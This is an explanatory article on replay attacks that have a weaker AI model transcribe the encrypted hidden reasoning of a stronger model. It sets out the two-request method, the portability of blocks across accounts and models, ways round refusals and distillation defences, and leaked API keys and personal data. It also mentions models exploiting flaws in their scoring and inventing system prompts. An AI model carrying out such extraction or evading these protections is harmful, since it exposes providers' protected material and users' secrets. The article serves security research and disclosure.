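# Model-as-transcriber attacks: using a weaker AI model to read what a stronger model keeps hidden

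## What hidden reasoning do providers send to their customers, and why?

A model-as-transcriber attack uses one AI model to write out text that another model from the same company produced and that the company keeps hidden. The best-documented case is in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026), by Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues. They recovered the step-by-step reasoning of leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by passing it, still encrypted, to weaker models from the same company. All three companies send this reasoning to their customers encrypted, so the customers cannot read it, and receive it back with later requests.

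### The trace, the summary and the answer

A large language model produces text in tokens, each roughly the size of a short word or a piece of one. Older commercial models started their answer with the first token. A reasoning model writes working text for itself before it answers, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought. In it, the model restates the problem, tries approaches, drops the ones that fail and checks intermediate results. This can improve its answers substantially. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its first reasoning model, o1, reports that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad with one attempt at each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model not trained to reason this way, solved 12%.

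Software developers use such models through an API, the interface by which one program sends requests to another. The provider is the company that runs the models and sells this access. A request to a reasoning model produces up to three texts: the raw trace, a summary of the trace, and the answer. The customer can read only the summary and the answer. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, a separate model writes the summary, and no setting returns the raw text. Most of Anthropic's recent models omit even the summary by default, so the customer gets an empty field followed by the answer. OpenAI's customers also have to ask for a summary, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*.

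Customers still pay for the whole trace, and OpenAI tells them how many tokens it used. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for a joke used 148 output tokens, 128 of them for hidden reasoning. Harder problems can take tens of thousands of tokens.

A summary is also written differently from a trace. OpenAI's sample summary, for a question about the capital of France, is a chatty paragraph in full sentences. The recovered traces read more like rough notes. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, reprints part of one in which GPT-5.5 plans the styling of a web page: "Need accessible primitives. Need think architecture."

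### Why providers hide the trace

OpenAI hid the traces of its reasoning models from the start. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to API customers, but the Claude 4 models return a summary and an encrypted copy (AWS, *Differences in thinking across model versions*, 2026).

In 2024, OpenAI justified hiding its models' reasoning traces mainly by the need to monitor them. A company that can read a model's reasoning may be able to catch the model planning something it should not do, such as manipulating a user. This works only if the trace is legible and reflects how the model reached its answer. If the company trained the trace to follow its content policy or please readers, the model might learn to write presentable reasoning that no longer shows how it reached its answer. OpenAI therefore decided not to train the trace this way. Without that training, the trace may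 contain things the company would not want to show users, so OpenAI hid it. It also cited "competitive advantage" and acknowledged that hiding the trace had disadvantages.

Evidence supports the monitoring argument. OpenAI found that models trained to write code learned to exploit flaws in how their work was scored, sometimes in programs too long for a person to review, and proposed reading the trace to catch them. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that watching the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But monitoring requires only that the trace stay untrained, and the reason for hiding it is the further judgement that untrained text is unfit to be seen.

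A raw reasoning trace may be unfit to show because it contains harmful content or repeats confidential instructions from an application's developer. OpenAI gives these two examples in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI advises developers not to show raw traces to end users, but it lets the developers read them. API customers are mostly developers too, so harmful content does not by itself explain why they get only a summary. The remaining reason, protection against copying, explains it better.

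Copying here means distillation, or training one model on another's outputs or reasoning. Reasoning traces are valuable training material for a rival because they show the method that the answer leaves out. Anthropic states in *Preserved thinking*, an article for API customers, that it encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, which it describes as an industrial activity that can involve thousands of fake accounts. It adds that a copied model can inherit the original's capabilities without the safeguards against misuse such as cyberattacks. This safety argument has some force, but a company protecting its lead would also choose to make it in public, and it is hard for outsiders to separate the two motives.

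### Why the trace leaves the provider's servers anyway

Providers send the reasoning trace to customers because of how their APIs handle memory, even though the obvious way to keep it secret would be not to send it.

A stateless API stores nothing between requests, so the customer's program continues a conversation by sending the whole of it again with the new message at the end. The customer has every part of the conversation in readable form except the reasoning trace.

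Losing an old reasoning trace may not matter much in simple question-and-answer exchanges, but it matters when the model uses tools. Suppose a user asks about the weather in Paris. The model reasons that it needs a forecast and ends its response with a call to a weather service. The customer's program looks up the forecast and sends it in a new request, and the model has to continue the task from there. Without the trace, it would have the tool call and the forecast but not the reasoning that connected them. This hardly matters for one lookup, but a coding task may involve a long chain of such calls.

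Anthropic therefore requires customers to return the reasoning while a tool call is in progress. Google Cloud's *Thought signatures* describes a similar requirement for Gemini 3 models. OpenAI put the benefit of returning the reasoning at about 3% on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks. That gain is modest, and the figure dates from the time of OpenAI's 2025 models o3 and o4-mini.

A provider could also store the traces itself and let customers refer to them by number, as OpenAI does by default in its main API. Some customers cannot use this option because the law or their own policy forbids suppliers to keep their data. OpenAI offers them zero data retention, under which it keeps neither prompts nor responses once it has processed a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). To support tool use without storing the trace, the server encrypts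 each new trace and sends it to the customer. When the customer sends the copy back, the server decrypts it in memory, uses it for the next response and discards it, without writing anything to disk.

This encrypted copy is the reasoning block. Google calls it a thought signature, and Anthropic puts it in a field named "signature". OpenAI offers it as an option for customers who need it, while Anthropic attaches it to every piece of reasoning its API returns. In documentation from 2025, Anthropic said the design lets Claude work "with minimal internal restrictions" while keeping its safety standards and a stateless API.

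### Why the blocks could travel

For a stateless API, a block only has to work when the same customer returns it to the same model in the same conversation. In practice the blocks were portable, meaning that the API also accepted them in another session, from another account or for another model. Much of this portability had ordinary uses.

A conversation may change models partway through. A developer may start a task on an expensive model and finish it on a cheaper one, or a safety filter may stop a request and send it to a fallback model. The earlier reasoning carries over if the second model can process the first one's blocks. Otherwise, the second model has only the visible text. Blocks may pass between models from the same provider. Anthropic's blocks also work across the companies that resell its models, so a customer can move from Anthropic's own API to Amazon's or Google's cloud mid-conversation.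 However, Anthropic has since tied the blocks of its newest models to the account that produced them or a linked one.

Developers also edit their conversations. Anthropic's documentation for these developers describes programs that rewrite the opening instructions at every request to insert the current time, add a reminder and delete it one step later, or change the set of tools halfway through. Long conversations also require compaction, in which the program replaces the oldest messages with a short summary and keeps the recent ones word for word. After any of these changes, the remaining blocks follow a different history from the one in which the model produced them. A developer may also branch a conversation by returning to an earlier point to try a second continuation. This sends the same block twice, so blocks can't expire after a single use.

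In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a customer complained that OpenAI would not supply encrypted reasoning for conversations it had stored. As a result, the customer could no longer move a conversation between projects or resume one after 30 days.

None of these uses requires one customer to be able to submit another customer's encrypted block. Panfilov and colleagues infer that storage on the customer's side requires portability "across contexts, users, and models", but it doesn't require portability across users. They also note that providers could have restricted decryption to the original conversation and model, though most chose the simpler and more permissive design.

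### What the encryption guarantees

The blocks behave like the output of authenticated encryption with associated data, a standard kind of cryptographic scheme. It has two operations:

Encrypt (K, N, A, P) → (C, T)

Decrypt (K, N, A, C, T) → P, or an error

P is the plaintext, here the reasoning trace. K is the key, a number that only the provider holds. N is the nonce, a non-secret value that the provider uses only once with a given key, so that two encryptions of the same text look unrelated. C is the ciphertext, the scrambled trace. T is the authentication tag, a short check value that nobody can compute without the key. A is the associated data, such as a version number or model name, which the scheme protects against alteration but does not hide. The tag depends on the nonce, the ciphertext and the associated data.

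Such a scheme gives the provider secrecy and integrity. A customer without the key can learn only the trace's approximate length from the ciphertext. If the customer changes even one bit of the block, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block, so nobody can alter a model's reasoning and send it back as genuine.

The scheme does not establish that a block belongs in the request that carries it. A matching tag proves that someone with the key once made the block, and the tag will still match a year later or when the block is sent from another customer's account. Sending a genuine, unaltered block in a request other than the one it was issued for is called a replay, and this kind of encryption does not prevent it by default. The provider has to add binding, for instance by including the customer's account number in the associated data and having the server fill in that number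 afresh from each incoming request. A block from a different account would then fail the check.

A second limit is that the encryption hides the trace from the customer but not from the model that handles the next request. The block's purpose is to return the trace to a model, so the server decrypts it and includes the trace as plain text in that model's input. Whether the trace then stays hidden from the customer depends on how the model behaves.

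### What outsiders know about the blocks

As of July 2026, no provider had published a detailed description of its scheme, according to Panfilov and colleagues. Outsiders' knowledge comes largely from the cryptographer Matthew Green, who examined the blocks in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He began this weekend project after an error message about a signature in one of Claude's reasoning blocks made him wonder why the blocks were signed.

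He could not decrypt the blocks, so he studied how they behaved. They grew with the amount of reasoning, which suggested that they contained the trace itself rather than a reference to a stored copy. Any change to the encrypted parts produced an error, which suggested authentication. Anthropic's blocks contained several opaque fields that are checked against one another, since altering any of them, or replacing one with its counterpart from another block, led to a rejection. The nonces were 12 bytes long, which is typical of two common ciphers, AES-GCM and ChaCha20. Anthropic calls the whole string a signature, but his tests of a 64-byte field in it found no actual digital signature.

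He guessed that OpenAI uses Fernet, a public format for encrypted tokens, and labelled his diagram as partly a guess. The sample block in OpenAI's guide supports him. A Fernet token starts with a fixed version number and its creation time, both unencrypted, and the first nine bytes of OpenAI's sample decode to that version number and an evening in May 2025. The block that Willison printed in August 2026 starts the same way. Fernet has no separate field for associated data, so if OpenAI uses plain Fernet, it would have to put any record of the rightful user or model inside the encrypted text and check it after decryption.

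Green also found that both providers accepted unaltered blocks from a different account, and he concluded that each probably used a single key for all customers. His evidence shows that the keys did not depend on the account, but a provider might still rotate among several keys. Panfilov and colleagues report that a block's header can include a key number. Rotation would make no difference to an attacker as long as the server picks the right key automatically.

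### The attack class

In a model-as-transcriber attack, the attacker obtains hidden material that a source model produced and submits it, unaltered, to a decoder model. The decoder model has legitimate access to the material, because the provider's servers decrypt it for that model, but is less protected against disclosure than the source model. The attacker then induces the decoder model to write the material out as ordinary output. The attacker never learns the key and doesn't have to overcome the source model's refusal to reveal its reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues, who worked with reasoning blocks, call the weaker model a "decryption oracle", the cryptographer's term for a system that decrypts on request for someone who does not hold the key. The encrypted record of a compacted conversation would also fit the definition, provided that a less protected model can process it.

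## How does a weaker model come to write out a stronger model's reasoning?

The attack grew out of a May 2026 experiment in which Green could replay reasoning blocks but could not reliably get a model to disclose their contents. Panfilov and colleagues succeeded in early July by replaying the blocks to weaker models.

### Green's replay experiments

Every block that Green altered produced an error, so he tried reusing unaltered blocks instead. In *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning*, he describes first resending older blocks within the same session, then moving blocks to another session, and finally to a session under a different account. Both companies' APIs accepted them. OpenAI's API also accepted a block from one model in a request to another. Green calls Anthropic's models "fussy" about this but does not explain the remark.

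The server can accept a block without the model reading it. Green took the absence of an error as a strong sign that the server had decrypted the block, but the trace might still have had no effect on the answer. For some models, the server always leaves old reasoning out of the input.

Green therefore looked for answers that could only have come from a replayed block. Most replays produced nothing visible. In one case, GPT-5.5 had reasoned about a social security number in the first session. Green replayed the encrypted block into a new session on a different account, and the model's answer included the same number, though he hadn't asked for it. A chance match is very unlikely, so this example shows that a replay can turn one account's hidden text into another account's readable output, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

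Green then tried to extract secrets on purpose. He had one session reason about sensitive data, passed the resulting block to a second session, and pushed that session to disclose the data. There were signs that the data entered the blocks when he asked the model to think about it. But if he had also told the first session to keep the data from the user, the model mostly obeyed, even after he replayed the block into a new session. This was probably because the block contained both the secret and the instruction, so replaying it carried over both. Green conceded that he had shown little except that the encrypted blocks might contain text the model would also say openly. He still believed that some request would produce the hidden data, and published partly so that someone else could look for it.

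Before publishing, he reported the replays to both companies' bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. His report included a separate finding, that the amount of hidden reasoning can itself leak information. OpenAI called the report unreproducible, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning to its documentation for developers. (Panfilov and colleagues attribute this second answer to the providers in general, which Green's account does not support.)

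Green called Anthropic's decision fine, and it was defensible on the evidence available in May, because he had not extracted anything that a model strongly resisted revealing. He still advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts before anyone found a use for them. By August, Anthropic had changed its position. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that it had begun building "short-term mitigations for the replay behaviors" described in the new paper.

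### The attack as a data flow

The attacker whom Panfilov and colleagues assume is an ordinary API customer, with no access to the provider's servers or to the models' internals. The attack takes two requests:

1. The attacker asks the source model a question. The model writes its reasoning trace and then its answer. The server encrypts the trace and returns it as a block next to the answer.
2. The attacker opens a new session with the decoder model and sends it the block, unchanged, with a request to write the reasoning out.
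3. The server checks the block's authentication tag, finds it valid and decrypts the block. It places the trace in the decoder model's input, where that model's own earlier reasoning would normally stand.
4. The decoder model copies the trace into its visible answer, and the server returns this answer as plain text.

In an example from Panfilov and colleagues' summary of the research, an attacker asks Claude Opus 4.8 for the largest prime divisor of 8,139,881. The visible answer gives the factorisation, 1627 × 5003, but not how Opus found it. The attacker then replays the block to Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model. Haiku's visible answer includes the small primes that Opus had tried and rejected.

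In the notation of authenticated encryption, the attacker submits a block (N, A, C, T) with a request R and receives

Y = W (Decrypt (K, N, A, C, T), R)

where W is the decoder model and Y is its visible answer. If W copies perfectly, Y equals the source model's trace P. In practice Y only approximates P, because a language model's output is partly random, and for this reason Panfilov and colleagues call their decoder models "fuzzy". Most of their transcripts came out close to the original traces in length.

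An attacker who asked the source model directly for its reasoning would have to overcome its training to refuse. They might also have to get past the provider's filters on inputs and outputs, some of which search the output for matching passages of protected text. In the replay attack, the source model receives only the first request, which is an ordinary question. If the attacker obtained the block from someone else, the source model receives no request from the attacker at all. Monitoring of the strongest models can therefore miss the extraction completely.

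The attack worked against all three providers, but it was harder against some than others. Panfilov and colleagues gave Haiku 4.5 the same instruction in every extraction they used to compare the lengths of traces and transcripts. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheap model they used against OpenAI, required different instructions for different blocks, repeated attempts, and ways around OpenAI's protections against distillation.

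### Portability across sessions, users and models

A block may be portable in three respects, and an attacker does not always need all of them.

Portability across sessions lets a customer reuse a block in a later conversation, or in a different order within the same one. Every version of the attack relies on this, because the attacker asks for the transcription outside the conversation that produced the block. On its own, portability across sessions would only let the attacker ask the source model again, in a conversation that the attacker constructs.

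Portability across models lets the attacker choose which model receives that request. Customers need portability to switch to a cheaper model mid-task, and the attack uses the same switch. An attacker who wants the reasoning behind their own questions needs only these two properties. The block is rightfully theirs and they can do everything from one account, so an account check would not stop them.

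If a block is portable across users, anyone who finds it in a published log can have it decoded. Green demonstrated this portability for OpenAI and Anthropic, and Panfilov and colleagues later used it at scale on blocks that other people had posted online. Green also pointed out that the single key he inferred would cover even customers with zero data retention.

In July 2026, Panfilov and colleagues systematically tested portability across models. They counted two models as compatible if the receiving model reacted to the replayed reasoning, which is stricter than only checking for the absence of an error.

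| Provider | Which models could process which blocks | Decoder model in the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Every model tested could process the blocks of every other, except those of Claude Fable 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The GPT-5.6 models could process one another's blocks and those of all earlier generations | GPT-5.6 Luna |
| Google | Every model tested could process the blocks of every other | Gemini Robotics 1.6 |

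Only Claude Fable 5 could process its own blocks, although it could also process those of the other Claude models. An attacker who wanted Fable 5's reasoning would have had to persuade Fable 5 to disclose it. The researchers do not explain this exception, and their comparison of lengths, which covers six Claude models, does not include Fable 5. The exception indicates that in July Anthropic could already restrict a model's blocks to that model, though the reasoning would be lost whenever a customer switched to another one.

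At OpenAI, compatibility ran in one direction. The older models tested did not react to blocks from the GPT-5.6 series, so an attacker could not take a new model's reasoning to an old model with outdated safeguards. The decoder had to come from the current generation, in which Luna was the weakest model. This may partly explain why extraction took more work at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where Haiku 4.5 could process blocks from the newer Opus 4.8. Google's models had hardly any compatibility restrictions. The researchers chose Gemini Robotics 1.6 over another small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, because it could also process blocks from the older Gemini 2.5 series.

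Green had trouble replaying blocks between Claude models in May, while Panfilov and colleagues found nearly all of them compatible in July. Neither source establishes why the results differ. Anthropic may have changed its API in between. The difference may also come from the tests. Panfilov and colleagues found that the position at which a replayed block takes effect in a conversation varies by model, so a replay that failed in one position might have worked in another.

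### Why a weak model is enough

Haiku 4.5 can write out Opus 4.8's reasoning even though it could not reliably solve the same problems. A typist can similarly copy out a mathematical proof without being able to follow it. Opus 4.8 has already done the reasoning, and the whole trace is in Haiku 4.5's input. At each step, Haiku 4.5 only has to find its place in the text and repeat the next token.

The decoder model must comply with the request to write out the reasoning, so a cheaper model can be the better choice. Providers train their leading models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning. According to Panfilov and colleagues, cheaper models, which providers optimise for cost and speed, often lack such strict defences. The Indian Express similarly reports that smaller models undergo less alignment training, the part of training that shapes how a model behaves and what it refuses. A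 plausible commercial reason is that rivals have little to gain from the reasoning of a provider's weakest model, so the provider has little reason to protect it. However, once that model can process the blocks of stronger models, protecting their reasoning also depends on the weaker model's refusals.

A simple calculation shows how much such a gap could matter. If a model complies with a single attempt with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

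1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

As an invented example, suppose the strong model complies 0.1% of the time and the weak one 40% of the time. The probability that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1%, for the strong model and 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or about 99.4%, for the weak one. The attacker would need roughly 5,100 attempts on the strong model to reach 99.4%.

An attacker who can choose among several compatible models will use the one with the highest p, so the trace is only as safe as the most compliant model that can process it. In the example, making the strong model ten times as resistant would not affect an attacker who uses the weak one. A new compatible model can also weaken the protection of blocks that customers already hold. The GPT-5.6 models could process blocks from every earlier generation, so the release of a cheap model in that series gave attackers another way to decode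 old reasoning. Panfilov and colleagues urge providers to pay close attention to their least capable and oldest models.

Real attempts are not independent. If a model refuses a request once, it will probably refuse the same request again, so repeating it ten times may achieve less than the formula predicts. An attacker who learns from each refusal may achieve more. The provider may also close the account after a few suspicious requests, which hurts an attacker who needs thousands of attempts far more than one who needs three.

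The evidence that the attack worked is stronger than the evidence for how much easier a weaker model makes it. Haiku needed only one fixed instruction and Luna needed extra work, but these are two cheap models from different companies. Comparing them does not show how much harder Opus 4.8 would have been than Haiku, or GPT-5.6 Sol than Luna. Panfilov and colleagues accept that attackers can also extract reasoning directly from a strong model, and argue only that using a weaker one makes large-scale extraction much easier.

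Later figures from OpenAI suggest that a frontier model may not be much of an obstacle to a determined attacker. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) describes an internal test in which automated attackers tried to recover reasoning that GPT-6 Astra had produced for an earlier prompt. The attackers succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against the model's original safeguards, which OpenAI has since strengthened. The rate was 22.9% for reasoning from the current request, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. The earlier-prompt test is closer to the replay attack, which also targets reasoning from a previous request.

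These rates can't be used in the formula above. The attackers in OpenAI's test adapted their methods to the target, so 54% is not the chance that one ordinary request succeeds, and GPT-6 Astra is a different model from those that Panfilov and colleagues attacked. Still, the test suggests that a provider's best model might have revealed its reasoning even if no weaker one had been available. Even if the weaker model refuses almost as often as the stronger one, using it still makes extraction cheaper and avoids the monitoring around the stronger model.

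### Why no cipher was broken

The encryption could be flawless and the attack would still work. Cryptographers test an encryption scheme against what they call a chosen-ciphertext attack, in which the attacker may have ciphertexts decrypted. The standard definition of security takes the form of a game:

1. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, m₀ and m₁.
2. A referee picks one of them at random, encrypts it under a secret key and hands over the result, the target ciphertext c*.
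3. The attacker may submit any other ciphertext and see its decryption. The rules forbid only c* itself.
4. The attacker guesses which message c* contains.

The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time. No scheme could meet this definition without the exception for c*, because an attacker could have c* decrypted and read the answer.

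The target ciphertext is the source model's block, and an API with a compliant decoder model lets the attacker submit it for decryption. The game forbids this, so the definition does not cover the situation. A longer key or a better cipher would not help, since the server holds the right key and uses it correctly.

Better-known attacks on encrypted web traffic also rely on a decryption oracle, but in those the attacker sends the server many altered ciphertexts and works out the plaintext from small differences in its reactions. Authenticated encryption blocks this method but not a replay, which leaves the ciphertext unchanged. Green's failed attempts to alter the ciphertext are consistent with the use of authenticated encryption.

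OpenAI describes real attacks in similar terms. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), about an attempt to extract its models' reasoning that summer, states that the operators "did not break our encryption" and instead manipulated interactions with the models. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, one of their methods was to take encrypted reasoning from one conversation and ask a model in another to decrypt it. OpenAI also confirmed that the attack paths reported by outside researchers were real. Those researchers' findings agree with OpenAI's claim that its encryption held, although the company has an interest in saying so.

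*Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols* (Denning and Sacco, 1981) describes a replay attack on a well-known method by which two computers agree on a temporary key. An intruder with an old key could resend the message that first delivered it, and the recipient would accept the old key as new. The message was genuine, but the recipient could not tell that it was out of date. Denning and Sacco proposed adding the time to each message. Reasoning blocks have a broader form of the same weakness, since they can be resent in the wrong place as well as at the wrong time.

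The 1981 remedy does not carry over easily, because a stateless API has to keep accepting old blocks from honest customers, whereas a recipient of temporary keys can refuse every old message. In a model-as-transcriber attack, the attacker also wants to read the message, while a thief who replays a payment order wants a second payment and need not be able to read the order. Replaying the message helps the attacker only because the receiving model can write it out.

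That part of the attack resembles what security researchers call the confused deputy problem. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes the original case. A compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose where it saved debugging output, and one user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. The compiler was the deputy, because it held a permission that its user lacked and could not distinguish actions for its own purpose from actions for the user's.

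In the replay attack, the provider's server and the decoder model share the deputy's role. The server can decrypt the block and the model can read the trace, while the attacker can do neither. The server checks that the block is genuine, but not whether this request may use it. The model is no better able to judge this, because it receives the trace as plain text where its own earlier reasoning would go.

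Hardy's user had no right to use the billing file. A customer with a reasoning block is entitled to have a model continue from the reasoning, but not to read it. Both uses begin with a request that contains a valid block, and they differ only once the model starts to write. If the customer replays their own block to a model that is allowed to process it, the server has no reason to refuse, and only the model's refusal or a filter on its output can keep the reasoning hidden.

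## How do we know that the transcript is the real reasoning?

Nobody outside the three companies can compare a transcript with the original trace. The customer has only the encrypted block and the decoder model's output, and language models can write convincing reasoning about almost anything. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot verify every token of their transcripts. The evidence that the transcripts are largely genuine is indirect, though some of it is strong.

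### How a model can invent hidden text

In May, Green tried to extract the system prompts of GPT and Claude through their APIs and got invented text, as he describes in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before a conversation and usually keeps from the user. Green concluded that neither model has one when accessed through the API, but both responded that they did and made up plausible text when he pushed them. Kimi 2.6, the model he used to run these experiments, described each result as a great discovery, but all of them turned out to be worthless.

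Green did extract secrets he had put into an application's instructions himself. In those cases he could check the result because he knew the right answer.

In a replay, unlike in Green's search for system prompts, the decoder model normally has something to copy. But if the server leaves the replayed trace out of the input, the decoder model is asked to transcribe text that isn't there. Haiku 4.5 sometimes replied that it had no earlier reasoning to transcribe. Panfilov and colleagues removed such replies with a keyword filter, which would not catch a fluent but made-up transcript. A transcript may also be partly genuine, for example if the decoder model copies the first half and makes up the rest.

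### The token-count test

From the billed token count, the customer knows at least how long the trace is. Panfilov and colleagues gave each source model 120 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and recorded the billed count, b. After the decoder model had transcribed each trace, they sent the transcript back to the source model as ordinary input and recorded how many tokens the API counted, t. They used the source model for this because different models may divide the same text into tokens differently. The length error is

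E = |1 − t/b|

For most problems the two counts were close, and this held for every model they tested. An invented example with a trace of 1,000 tokens shows what a close match can and cannot detect:

| Transcript | Tokens | Length error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 1,000 | 0 |
| Summary | 200 | 0.80 |
| Copy that stops early | 600 | 0.40 |
| Copy with 300 tokens reworded as 290 | 990 | 0.01 |
| Copy with 150 tokens replaced by 150 invented ones | 1,000 | 0 |

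If the error in length is small, the transcript can't be a summary, since the decoded Claude traces were about five times as long as the summaries Anthropic supplies. It also can't be a copy that stops early. It could still be reworded or contain invented passages of the right length.

The test makes it unlikely that the decoder model invented the whole transcript. The model receives the block but not the programming problem, and the traces differ in length, so its output can match them one by one only if it depends on what is in each trace.

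How much the match proves also depends on how the researchers chose the transcripts. For Claude, they discarded refusals and similar failures but did not select by length, so the close match does not come from such selection. For GPT, they generated up to 50 transcripts of each trace and kept the one with the smallest length error. If that error was still above 0.1, they tried again with a second decoder model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For Gemini, they generated up to 20, took the three closest in length and had another model merge them.

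Selecting by length can produce a good match even when most of the transcripts are poor. Suppose each transcript has a 10% chance of coming within 5% of the billed length. The chance that at least one of 50 does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The GPT and Gemini results therefore show little about how accurate a typical attempt is. Panfilov and colleagues describe the GPT transcripts as variable in quality and the individual Gemini transcripts as noisy.

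Another of their experiments suggests that transcripts did not automatically come close to the billed length. They decoded reasoning about problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems that year, and kept only transcripts within 5% of the billed length. This left one transcript per problem for 18 problems with Opus 4.8 and 15 with GPT-5.6 Sol. If they started with all 30 problems, they discarded 12 transcripts for Opus and 15 for Sol.

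### A second length check

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) repeated the length check on a much larger set of mathematics questions. The researchers needed full traces for their distillation experiments and obtained them with a variant of the same attack. Haiku 4.5 decoded Claude Sonnet 4.6's reasoning, and GPT-5.6 Luna decoded GPT-5 mini's.

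Javaheri and colleagues counted a Claude transcript as a match if its length was within 1% of the reported token count, or within three tokens for short traces. 99.9% of the Sonnet transcripts matched, and 99.4% did when Sonnet reasoned at maximum effort. The figure for GPT-5 mini was also 99.9%, but by a looser standard. OpenAI rounds this model's reasoning count to multiples of 64, so they accepted any length within 64 tokens of the reported count. For a trace of 640 tokens, that allows an error of 10%.

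The rounding also weakens the original test's assumption that the reported counts are exact, which Panfilov and colleagues made because customers pay based on those counts. The rounding was in place by September 2026 and may be older, since OpenAI's example of a request for a joke shows 128 reasoning tokens, also a multiple of 64.

The Claude results are impressive, but the traces were short. Half had no more than about 175 tokens, or 430 at maximum effort, and a model is less likely to lose its place in a few paragraphs than in the long traces of a coding task. The paper also does not say whether the researchers retried transcripts that failed the check. If they did, 99% describes the outcome after retries rather than the reliability of one attempt. The check is also not fully independent, because Panfilov is an author of both papers and both used the same decoder models. It supports the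 claim that the attack recovers traces of the right length, but it does not show whether their wording is accurate.

### Details that the decoder model could not have guessed

The best evidence about wording comes from text too specific to guess. Panfilov and colleagues decoded reasoning blocks from logs that developers had published and found 704 distinct sensitive items in ordinary users' sessions. These included 62 API keys, the long, random strings that programs use like passwords.

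By the researchers' count, 51 of these keys also appear in the readable part of the same log. The decoder model received only the block, so it could not have copied the keys from the readable part, and it could not have guessed them. The researchers do not present this as a test of accuracy, but it may be the most convincing one in their paper. It shows that the decoder model read the trace and copied at least those strings correctly, though the surrounding sentences could still contain errors.

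Of the 704 items, 64 appear nowhere else in the log. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that the source model may have drawn them from its memory, or that users may have deleted them from the visible text before publishing. These items matter most for privacy because the rest of the log doesn't reveal them, but they are weaker evidence that the transcripts are accurate. An email address made up by the decoder model would also appear nowhere else, and it could pass as genuine because the researchers judged items by their form.

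They also ran a test with data they already knew. ClawBench, a set of browser tasks for AI agents, gives every agent the same fictional user with a name, address, date of birth, email address and password. The researchers decoded the reasoning in the public logs of 75 runs by Opus 4.7 and 81 by GPT-5.5, then looked for eight of this user's details. They recovered most of the details from both models, but they recovered a password or session token only from Opus 4.7.

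This is evidence that the transcripts reflect the real reasoning, because the decoder model did not receive the fictional user's file. But it does not give an error rate. The researchers knew the user's details but not the traces, so when a password was missing from a transcript, they could not tell whether the decoder had made a copying error or the source model had never mentioned the password in its reasoning. A stricter test would put a new random string into each request, have the source model repeat it in its reasoning, and count how often the transcript reproduces it exactly. Green's replay of a social security number resembled such a test, but he reports only one clear success.

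Comparing the transcript with the provider's summary is another check that Panfilov and colleagues did not use. The model that writes the summary works from the original trace, while the decoder model, as they describe the attack, receives only the encrypted text. If the summary and the transcript share an arbitrary detail, that detail probably comes from the trace.

In one AIME problem, about the area of a plane region, the transcript of Opus 4.8's reasoning includes a half-remembered, incorrect area of 225√3/2. Anthropic's summary contains the same value, although the calculation that follows in the transcript gives 507√3. A decoder model inventing a solution would be very unlikely to make the same mistake. In another problem, the summary and the transcript give the same coordinates for every point. The researchers published these pairs of summaries and transcripts to show that summaries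 can misrepresent the reasoning, and they do not report how often such details agree.

OpenAI's own filter may be evidence that some passages are genuine. Its API blocked certain GPT transcripts, and Panfilov and colleagues concluded that this often happened when the output reproduced a long enough passage of the original reasoning. If they are right, in those cases OpenAI's system had matched the output word for word with the real trace. But they inferred this from the API's behaviour, and another rule could have blocked the same outputs.

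### Reasoning that is hard to read

Some GPT transcripts are so garbled that a model seems unlikely to have invented them to satisfy a request. In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-5 think through an obscure chemistry topic and answer with a single word. The transcript begins "We need need comply", then goes through several reactions, includes doubts about getting their details right, and settles on one called the Neber rearrangement. Its length matches the length OpenAI reported for the original trace.

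A model making up a trace would more likely write the clear prose it normally produces. Panfilov and colleagues also found that the oddities resembled ones Schoen and colleagues reported in 2025. Several of that earlier study's authors were at OpenAI, which can read its models' raw reasoning.

However, the decoder model was GPT-5.6 Luna, and the researchers found the same kind of shorthand in the reasoning of the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Luna may reason that way too, in which case a trace it invented could look just as garbled. A model that loses its place while copying may also produce fragments. And since the researchers usually kept the GPT transcript closest in length to the hidden reasoning, the 1:1 ratio is less remarkable than it seems.

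The published examples suggest that at least some of the oddities come from the source models. In GPT-5.5's notes on styling a web page, one sentence after another starts with "Need". One GPT-5 transcript repeatedly breaks off in stray quotation marks, with remarks such as "But what overshadow". Luna was the main decoder model for both, so if it had supplied the style, the two should look more alike. These are a few chosen examples, though, and the researchers did not measure the difference.

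### What would settle the question

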